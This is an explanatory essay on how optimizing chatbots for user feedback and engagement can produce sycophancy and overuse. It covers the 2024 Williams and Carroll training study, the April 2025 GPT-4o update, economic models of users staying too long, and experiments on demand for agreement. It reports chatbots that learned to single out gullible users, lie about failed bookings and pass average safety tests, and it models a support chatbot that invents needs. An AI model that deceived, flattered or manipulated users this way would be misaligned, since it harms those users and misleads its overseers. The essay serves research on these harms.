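In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small Llama model that already had safety training and repeatedly trained it on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models. These users wanted support for a harmful habit, a flight booking, advice on a risky choice, or agreement about politics. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had gone through, because those replies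 earned better ratings.

A chatbot can learn harmful behaviour even if few users reward it. In one experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations were "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. Background descriptions portrayed these users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. The trained chatbot identified the gameable users and encouraged their harmful behaviour, but gave the others suitable advice. It did the same when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

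Such a chatbot is hard to detect from average test scores. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the version trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to change its behaviour, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

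These are small models by today's standards, and no real person took part. Williams and colleagues wrote the conditions under which the simulated users would reward bad advice, and they acknowledge that one of the four settings is unrealistic. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long because training on longer ones was unstable. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce targeting without anyone asking for it, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

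### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chai and Meta's character team openly sought more engagement. Meta did not want an assistant that says goodbye to people who have just said hello. With OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, it is harder to separate what the company wanted from what its training happened to produce.

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that when one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential".

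The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It hasn't published a comparison with the thumbs signal removed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

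The new version, known internally as HH, generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people in the A/B test liked it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these people were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt wrong, and one member said it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

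By Sunday, complaints had convinced OpenAI to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The restored version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but the restored version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains. GPT-4o still had devoted users when Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would retire it on 13 February 2026.

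Neither OpenAI's account nor the newspaper's suggests that anyone asked for a model that flattered users. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its models were supposed to avoid sycophancy, and the flattery looks like a side effect of rewarding what users approved of. But staff had raised the problem before the release, and managers gave more weight to the figures and chose to go ahead. The company also chose to keep the earlier version after it knew about the fault.

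Return visits could also shape the product without being part of any reward model. Engineers made many candidate versions, tested a handful on users, and released one that brought people back more often. Over many updates, this selection favours whatever makes people return, including traits no one has noticed. The same is true of Meta's weekly tests.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and let behaviour or personality problems block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce even small updates. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking.

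Some users found the safer version of ChatGPT cold. By October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, was telling staff that it wasn't connecting with people. His message linked to a memo that called for more daily users. OpenAI now lets customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, including "friendly".

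## Models of a user who stays longer than is good for them

Companies can train a chatbot so that people send it more messages. Economists often assume that those people are better off, because someone who could close the app but doesn't must prefer to stay. This assumption relies on revealed preference, which means inferring what people want from what they choose. Three formal models describe how this inference can fail, so that users spend more time with a chatbot but benefit less. All three are theoretical and use no data from real chatbots.

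### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The paper's model is about feeds of posts and videos, but it also applies fairly well to chatbots if each reply counts as an item in the feed.

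Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the latest reply and, if it is tempting, carries on without thinking. The reflective self gets a chance to leave only when a reply isn't tempting. It also decides whether to open the app, correctly predicting how long the impulsive self will then stay. Only the reflective self's gains count as the user's benefit.

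Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of a reply while the person still has a use for the conversation.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in that time.
- *q* is the probability, after each reply, that the person still has a use for another.
- *p* is the probability that a reply tempts the person to carry on automatically.

The useful part of the conversation lasts 1 / (1 − *q*) replies on average, and the person gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, the person stays for another *p* / (1 − *p*) replies on average and loses *W* on each. Therefore

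expected benefit = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *pW* / (1 − *p*),

expected length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*).

If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective self never opens the app. Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the useful part lasts five replies and is worth 10 in total. The table shows what happens as the company makes the replies more tempting and changes nothing else.

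| Probability that a reply tempts (*p*) | Average replies per conversation | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of conversations would interpret the first four rows as steady progress. Then, when *p* passes about 0.91, the user deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants its users to be happy, but it still fails because it treats longer conversations as a sign of happiness. A company that earns money from advertisements has a further reason to make the same mistake.

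Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even without weakness of will, the version with the longest use can be worse for users, because it holds their interest for longer while giving them less each time. For example, a chatbot might spread one good answer over several replies, so that *v* falls to 1.5 and *q* rises to 0.9. Even with no temptation, conversations double to ten replies and the benefit halves to 5. The user is still behaving sensibly, since each further reply is worth more than leaving.

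A more tempting chatbot can also be more valuable. A funny one, for example, is harder to leave but also better company. If *v* rises with temptation, so that it equals 3 + *p*, the benefit climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, then falls to zero at about *p* = 0.94. If no version of the product is very tempting and all offer roughly the same value per reply, the version people use longest will also be close to the best for them. In this model, high engagement is therefore not in itself a reason to worry.

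The model's weakest assumption is that the reflective self decides when to come back. If opening the app has become a reflex, frequent visits are no better evidence of benefit than long ones. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, gives this worry some support. Participants who were dependent on chatbots differed from the others in how often they used them and how much their use had grown, but not significantly in session length.

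A chatbot also differs from a feed because the user has to write something, which gives the reflective self a moment to intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to cases where the user picks the next item from several options, any of which may tempt them. If each option independently has a 20% chance of tempting the user, there is a 59% chance that at least one of four will. A reply that ends with four suggested questions resembles this case, because the user can tap one instead of writing.

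### Teaching the algorithm by walking away

If a product adapts to what people do, a reflective user could change it by behaving differently. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead the user must look for this to be worthwhile.

One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which keeps people talking but can delay their progress. Suppose it also has a mode that challenges them. The user's reflective self decides whether to engage with the mode on offer, and the impulsive self then determines how long the conversation lasts. Affirming conversations last longer, so an algorithm that maximises engagement will offer them unless it learns that the user tends to refuse them. Some users benefit more from affirmation, and the algorithm has to infer from behaviour whether a given user is one of them.

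Suppose that for one user an affirming conversation is worth 0.9 and a challenging one is worth 1. Walking away from the affirming mode costs 0.9 today and gains 0.1 in every later conversation, so the user needs nine later conversations to break even, or ten in all. In general, the user must look ahead by more than

*r*<sub>b</sub> / (*r*<sub>b</sub> − *r*<sub>a</sub>) conversations,

where *r*<sub>a</sub> is the value of the tempting mode and *r*<sub>b</sub> is the value of the better one. A user who looks less far ahead accepts the affirming mode every time and never gets the other. Over 100 conversations, that user collects 90, while one who walks away at the start collects 99.

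The closer the two modes are in value, the more patience the user needs. If an affirming conversation were worth only 0.5, the user would break even after two conversations, but at 0.99 it would take 100. If enough other users want the challenging mode and refuse the affirming one, the algorithm offers the challenging mode from the start, so nobody needs foresight.

Shirali finds that a low-effort way to register disapproval, such as a "not interested" button, makes this easier. Suppose pressing the button takes 0.05 units of effort, and affirming conversations last twice as long as challenging ones. The user's best plan is to press the button and still accept the affirming conversation about half the time. The user then gives up 0.5 instead of 0.9 and breaks even after six conversations instead of ten.

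All this assumes that users know what each kind of conversation is worth to them, which is doubtful in therapy, where it may take months to tell what helped. It also assumes that the algorithm starts with an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, and that it adapts to the individual. A chatbot with a memory of past conversations might adapt in this way to some extent. But Meta's teams trained their models on data pooled from many users, and in such a system one person's early exit has almost no effect, so a user who leaves early gives up the rest of the conversation for practically nothing in return.

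Leaving is also an ambiguous signal, because people who got a good answer leave quickly too. A button for reporting what was wrong avoids this ambiguity, which may be a better reason to have one than the four conversations it saves.

### A chatbot that overstates the need for support

Users need to know roughly what is good for them in order to steer a chatbot or decide to stay away from it. Pahuja, Guo and Syed (2026), in *Sweet Little Lies*, study an emotional-support chatbot that has more information about the user's state than the user does. Their paper, which they describe as research in progress, uses Bayesian persuasion, a theory in which a sender chooses a policy for what to tell a receiver, and the receiver knows the policy and draws the correct conclusions from each message.

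Suppose that on any given evening a user needs support with probability 0.3. The chatbot observes whether the user needs support and says either "you need support" or "you are fine". Talking to the chatbot is worth 0.4 to the user when support is needed, staying away is worth 0.6 when it isn't, and either mistake is worth nothing. The user therefore talks to the chatbot only if they think the probability of needing support is at least 0.6. The chatbot earns 1 whenever the user talks to it.

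With no chatbot to give advice, the user goes by the 0.3, stays away, and gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on average. The chatbot's best policy is to report every real need and also to invent one on some of the good evenings. If *p* is now the probability of needing support and *x* is the user's threshold, the probability of a lie on a good evening is

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *x*) / *x*] = (0.3 / 0.7) × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

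Over 100 evenings, the chatbot reports a need on all 30 evenings when there is one and on 20 of the other 70. Of these 50 reports, 30 are true, which is exactly the 60% the user requires. The user therefore talks to the chatbot on half the evenings, and the average payoff is (30 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.42, the same as without the chatbot.

| Chatbot's policy | Evenings with a conversation, out of 100 | User's average payoff |
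| --- | --- | --- |
| No chatbot | 0 | 0.42 |
| Lies as often as the user will tolerate | 50 | 0.42 |
| Always tells the truth | 30 | 0.54 |
| Always reports a need, to a user who believes it | 100 | 0.12 |

Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can raise engagement without making the user worse off, but that is true only in comparison with having no chatbot. They treat a truthful chatbot as if it gave the user no information. A truthful one would bring the user in on the 30 evenings that matter and raise the payoff to 0.54, and a deceived user gets none of that gain.

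The last row of the table falls outside their model because it describes a user who doesn't know that the chatbot lies. Real users are probably somewhere between this user and the ones in the model. Knowing about the risk may not be enough to protect them, since *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) finds that even an ideally rational user who suspects flattery can spiral into false beliefs.

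Pahuja and colleagues also argue that self-knowledge protects users, because people who feel fine are harder to persuade and the chatbot must lie less to convince them. This doesn't always follow. Suppose users judge how they are correctly 75% of the time. To convince everyone, the chatbot can lie on only about 10% of good evenings, which gets it 36.7 conversations per 100 evenings. It gets slightly more, 37.5, by lying on six out of seven good evenings and convincing only the people who already feel low. Self-knowledge then protects the people who feel fine but leaves the others exposed to far more lies.

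The model also covers only a single yes-or-no decision each evening, so it can't explain why a conversation continues. It also leaves out rival chatbots, though a truthful competitor could offer the same user 0.54 instead of 0.42.

### Whether users learn, compare and leave

The main objection to all three models is that providers compete for users. People notice wasted evenings, hear from friends about something better, and try it. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) formalizes this idea in a model where AI providers would like to steer users towards actions that suit the providers. Each provider commits to a way of conversing, and each user, after some experimenting, picks the provider that is best for her.

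The objection is strong where users can check the results, as a programmer can when code doesn't run. It is weaker for emotional support, because a user would have to compare how two chatbots affected months of their life, and they would probably have changed in other ways in the meantime.

Competition can also make services more addictive. *Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) models free services that earn money from attention. Making a service more addictive makes it less worth joining, but people who do join give it more of their time. Competition discourages addictive design because each service has to be good enough to join, but also encourages it because each can gain by taking attention from the other. If people have little attention to spare, the second effect is stronger, and two competing services are more addictive than a monopoly. If they have plenty, competition makes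 services less addictive or leaves them as they were.

The harmful result requires multihoming, meaning that people can use more than one service. If people could join only one, competing services would not be addictive at all. They would also not be addictive if they charged a price that didn't depend on time spent, which supports the earlier argument that subscriptions weaken the incentive to prolong conversations. But users aren't necessarily better off paying, because they can lose more from the price than they did from the addictive features.

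In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the consumer foresees the harm before joining. Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive Platform Design*, assume that only some social media users do. A dominant platform that shows more harmful but engaging content gets more time from its users but risks losing those with foresight. If there are few of them, the platform lets them go and shows everyone else as much harmful content as it can. Those who leave gain almost nothing, because the rival knows they have no good alternative and can leave them barely better off than if they used neither platform. In this case, improving the rival's product doesn't help any user.

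If many users have foresight, the dominant platform has to restrain itself to keep them, which benefits everyone. So how reassuring it is that users will leave depends on how many would leave and what happens to those who stay. Both models describe feeds funded by advertising, so their results apply most directly to chatbots funded the same way.

### Telling overuse from satisfaction

The models make different predictions from ordinary satisfaction, but the difference rarely shows in the length of conversations. These observations would be more informative:

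| Observation | If people stay because they are satisfied | If they stay longer than is good for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A change lengthens conversations | As many people or more keep coming | Some people stop coming |
| The app suggests a break | Most people carry on | Many leave at once |
| The app offers optional time limits | Few people want them | Many use them, and some would pay |
| Researchers ask how long people wanted to stay | About as long as they did | Less |
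| A clinician checks who needed support | The chatbot's messages match | The chatbot reports too many needs |

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest most of these tests, apart from the clinician's check. The first test works because people with more to do elsewhere give up sooner. In the worked example, raising *p* from 0 to 0.8 leaves the original user with a benefit of 6. For someone whose time is worth 2 per reply instead of 1, the benefit falls from 5 to −3, and that person quits. By this standard, the results of Meta's tests of its characters look fairly good, since people used the characters on a larger share of days in most of the versions that increased messages. But those tests lasted only a week, and they don't identify people who return by reflex.

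Surveys can also mislead. With *p* at 0.8 in the same example, longer conversations are on average more valuable to the user than shorter ones, because many of them are long for good reasons. A company that surveyed users after each conversation would find that the long ones scored best and might decide to lengthen them all. But the product is still worse than the version without temptation, where a ten-reply conversation is worth 20 instead of 6.5. Comparing versions of the product is therefore more useful than comparing conversations within one version.

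Return visits are also hard to interpret. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that people returned to a content platform sooner after longer sessions. The median gap was about 2.7 hours shorter after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after briefer ones. Either satisfaction or habit would produce this pattern. Asking people whether they enjoyed the time might help separate the two, as *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) does in experiments where wanting and liking diverged.

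The clearest evidence so far that people stay longer than they want to comes from time limits, though on social media rather than conversational AI. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, in which a randomly chosen group received a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The tool was optional, but 89% used it, and the group's social media use fell by 16%, or 22 minutes a day, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that they had been spending more time on their apps than they wanted to.

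Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model and attribute 31% of participants' social media use to self-control problems. They think the tool for setting limits would have had a smaller effect if the experiment had not walked people through using it. The 31% figure can't be applied to chatbots, because people use them for many tasks they would be happy to finish.

Even these tests can miss a loss. Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who could use AI for a quick result or learn more by working without it. If the quick result is tempting and resisting it takes effort, having AI available can leave the researcher worse off even if they never use it, and usage logs would not show this loss.

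People who overuse a product may still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, but note that social media platforms are still worth many billions of dollars a year to their American users. In the worked example with *p* at 0.8, the user stays for four replies too many but is still better off than if the chatbot didn't exist.

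## Agreement: why people return to a chatbot that takes their side

Most people enjoy hearing that they are right, and in experiments they say they would return to a chatbot that tells them so. A company that wants return visits therefore has some reason not to reduce sycophancy, or even to increase it. That reason is stronger if people want more agreement than chatbots already give them, but so far there is little evidence that they do.

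### How often chatbots side with the user

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on three kinds of request, 11,587 in total. Some were general questions about personal matters. Another 2,000 came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided in every case that the poster had behaved badly. The rest were statements about harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

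On average, the models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since it matches the average of the results for the three kinds of request. On the general questions, the models' rate was 48 points above the human rate of 39%. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit cases and 47% of the harmful ones. These rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. The typical model gave about 885 such replies to the 3,027 general questions, so most of its answers took no clear side.

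Chatbots also tend to agree when nobody's feelings are at stake. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked people to work out the rule behind a series of numbers. The rule was that the numbers were even. Of those who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who used an unmodified chatbot. The unmodified chatbot kept offering examples that fitted the person's guess, as did a version that the researchers had instructed to do so.

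Chatbots' tendency to take the user's side doesn't appear to be growing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. In each request, the user was leaning towards one of two options. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but neither the share of supporting arguments nor ratings of flattery and agreement have shown a significant trend since 2024.

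### What people like about it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, and registered their analyses in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either backed them or didn't.

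In the live chats, agreement left people 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, where people were 43% and 62% more convinced and 21% and 28% less willing to make repairs. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the chatbot, compared with 50% after an approving one.

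Participants nevertheless rated the replies of the chatbot that had agreed with them 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher. In the live chats, this last difference was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

A friendly tone explains little of this. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how people judged the quarrel or how much they wanted to return. In another experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants liked the reply more, but agreement influenced them as much as it influenced the others.

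People seem to prefer a chatbot that takes their side mainly because they feel it understands them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than people who picked the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

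In three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that participants consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that disagreed with them. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, explains that the last experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots offer facts on one side of the issue and others validate or disagree without offering any. Validation accounted for people's enjoyment, while the one-sided facts made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. A chatbot might therefore keep much of its appeal if it warmly acknowledged a user's view and then gave the facts on both sides.

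### Whether people want still more agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 American adults, each of whom completed ten of thirty decision tasks. In one task they divided money between a savings account and a stock fund, and in another they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. They first indicated which way they leaned. Then, depending on the task, they talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of its arguments supporting the participant's leaning. The instruction raised that share to 77%.

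The extra agreement made the chatbot slightly less popular. On five-point scales, people rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They also chose between the same chatbot and a different one for a later conversation, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of these choices for 1% of participants. On average, 65% wanted the same one. Extra sycophancy lowered that share by 1.5 percentage points, a difference that could fairly easily be due to chance. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised it by 5.6 points, so a company that wanted people to come back would have gained far more by using a better model than by making the chatbot more flattering.

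Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already offer about as much validation as users like. Naveed and Fain (2026) found some support for this in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, in which 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. Participants rated their satisfaction with the unmodified version at an average of 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.76 for a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement. Two versions instructed to be more sycophantic scored no better than the unmodified one, although with about 50 people per version the study could have missed a modest difference.

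Naveed and Fain also found that people averaged 3.28 exchanges per topic with the most sycophantic version and 3.57 with the one that put accuracy first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second study, in which 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, found no difference either. Neither study found evidence that agreement by itself prolongs a conversation, but both used short assigned tasks, so they can't rule out an effect on someone chatting at home with no task to finish.

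By contrast, the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 reportedly brought people back more often, but it changed more than how agreeable the chatbot was.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy drives engagement, while Conlon and Schwardmann find no demand for more of it. Much of this conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons.

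| Study | Versions compared | Subject | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheng and colleagues | Approving and disapproving | Personal conflicts | Stated likelihood of returning | 13% higher with approval |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging | Personal advice | Which one people would continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
| Naveed and Fain | Unmodified and accuracy first | Policy questions | Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.41 and 3.76 |
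| Naveed and Fain | More sycophantic and unmodified | Policy questions | Satisfaction, out of 5 | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic and ordinary | Mostly economic decisions | Choice of chatbot, with a small chance of being carried out | 1.5 points lower with more sycophancy |

The most important difference between the studies is the baseline. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do, so they were in effect comparing an ordinary chatbot with an unusually disapproving one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an unusually agreeable one. Both results can be true if people dislike a chatbot that takes the other side, are happy with the usual amount of agreement, and gain nothing from more.

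Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues made a neutral version by using a second model to remove affirming language from the replies. Participants still preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so its appeal doesn't come only from people's dislike of being contradicted.

Whether people want flattery probably also depends on the subject. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may want to hear that they are a decent person, while someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult a chatbot on tasks with a correct answer than on moral ones, so their experiment provides little evidence about demand for flattery in the conversations where people are most likely to want it.

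The experiments also measured willingness to return in different ways. Saying that they would return commits people to nothing, and they may say it out of goodwill towards a chatbot that has just been nice to them. A choice that might be carried out is better evidence, though a 1% chance of having one more short conversation is a weak incentive. None of these experiments took people with a real quarrel and gave them a choice with consequences between an ordinary chatbot and a more flattering one, which would be the most direct test of whether companies could gain by making their chatbots agree with users more.

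### Agreement and the decisions people make

In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, even though it tended to support whatever they were inclined to do. Without a chatbot, people who began with opposite leanings made choices that were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely choices on a task normally vary.) Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. With the more sycophantic one, the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned.

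Their explanation is that even slanted advice contains information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and on tasks with a correct answer, people who talked to it made smaller errors. Users may also expect some flattery and discount it, which would fit the finding that choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often.

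This doesn't contradict the effects on apologies, because Cheng and colleagues had no group that decided without advice. Some of the difference they found may have come from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to apologise, rather than from the agreeable one discouraging them. Conlon and Schwardmann make a similar point about politics, where Rathje and colleagues' standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes. A chatbot can therefore be too agreeable and still leave people better informed than if they had consulted nobody, though it might also leave them less willing to apologise than a blunt friend would have.

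### How it compares with friends

Chatbots compete with friends, partners and relatives for some conversations, and agreeing with users may help them do so. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people said they valued emotional support and validation much more from someone close to them than from AI, but wanted practical information equally from both. In a separate experiment, people who discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot rated it higher on emotional support and validation than others rated a neutral one, but no higher on information.

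A single conversation also slightly changed how people thought about talking to a friend. In another experiment, with 592 people, those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to feel understood by a confidant they had chosen, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. The effects were 0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations, respectively.

The longest experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about situations where they might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. At the end, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than that of people who had used a neutral chatbot.

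People in the sycophantic group were also a little less satisfied with their contact with other people, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups did not differ in mood or in how much time they spent with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute part of the lower satisfaction to people comparing others with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13. People felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

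Three weeks is too short to tell whether these effects last. If they do, people could return to an agreeable chatbot without enjoying it any more than before, simply because talking to a friend has come to seem like more work.

### Wanting to return and finding it hard to stop

People can want to return to a chatbot and still find it easy to stop using it. The title of Cheng and colleagues' paper refers to dependence, but their experiments measured trust and how likely participants said they were to use the chatbot again. The researchers didn't ask participants to cut down, and didn't find out whether any of them wanted to.

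The three-week experiment also can't show whether agreement makes people return, because the researchers scheduled the conversations and paid participants for them. Most participants completed all twelve conversations, and the dropout rate didn't differ significantly between the chatbots. If agreement had made the conversations hard to give up, the payment could have hidden that effect by keeping the other groups coming back too.

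In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore and colleagues (2026) studied logs from people who had got into serious trouble, in which chatbots had encouraged the users' false beliefs. The chatbots claimed in 37.5% of their messages that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance. One told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". It is easy to see why someone would want to continue such a conversation, but the high rate of flattery alone doesn't show that flattery kept these people talking, and they may also have sought it out.

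### How users notice, and what they do about it

People can recognise heavy flattery when researchers ask them to look for it. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for rating chatbots, participants scored highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations above less sycophantic ones.

Users are much worse at noticing sycophancy while they are busy with something else. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with two chatbots, one that confirmed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Only seven students described a difference related to agreement, and several blamed their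 own questions for the poorer answers.

Users can also mistake agreement for fairness, which leaves them no reason to discount the chatbot's advice. In Cheng and colleagues' study, participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "honest". In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

Obvious flattery can put people off. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that a chatbot lost trust when it complimented users and also shifted its position towards theirs, but gained trust when it shifted its position in a neutral tone. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, trust fell among those whose chatbot agreed with false claims and rose among the rest. A company that trained its chatbot to avoid complaints might therefore make its sycophancy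 harder to notice without reducing it.

Warning people that a chatbot is sycophantic helps only partly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot and made them rely on it less. But after reading its advice, people who had seen a label were about as sure that they were in the right as people who hadn't, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

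Some users test whether a chatbot is just agreeing with them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described proposing deliberately bad business ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, asking the same question with a different slant, or giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. One user had learned to skip the compliments and go straight to the content.

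The most common remedy, mentioned in about 8% of the discussions, was to write instructions asking for criticism. Some users found that this worked, but others thought it made the answers less intelligent. One moved to Grok, a rival chatbot, and was pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Positive feelings about ChatGPT's agreement were about as common as serious concerns, appearing in roughly 10% and 9% of discussions by a rough keyword count. Some people credited its validation with helping them through trauma or isolation.

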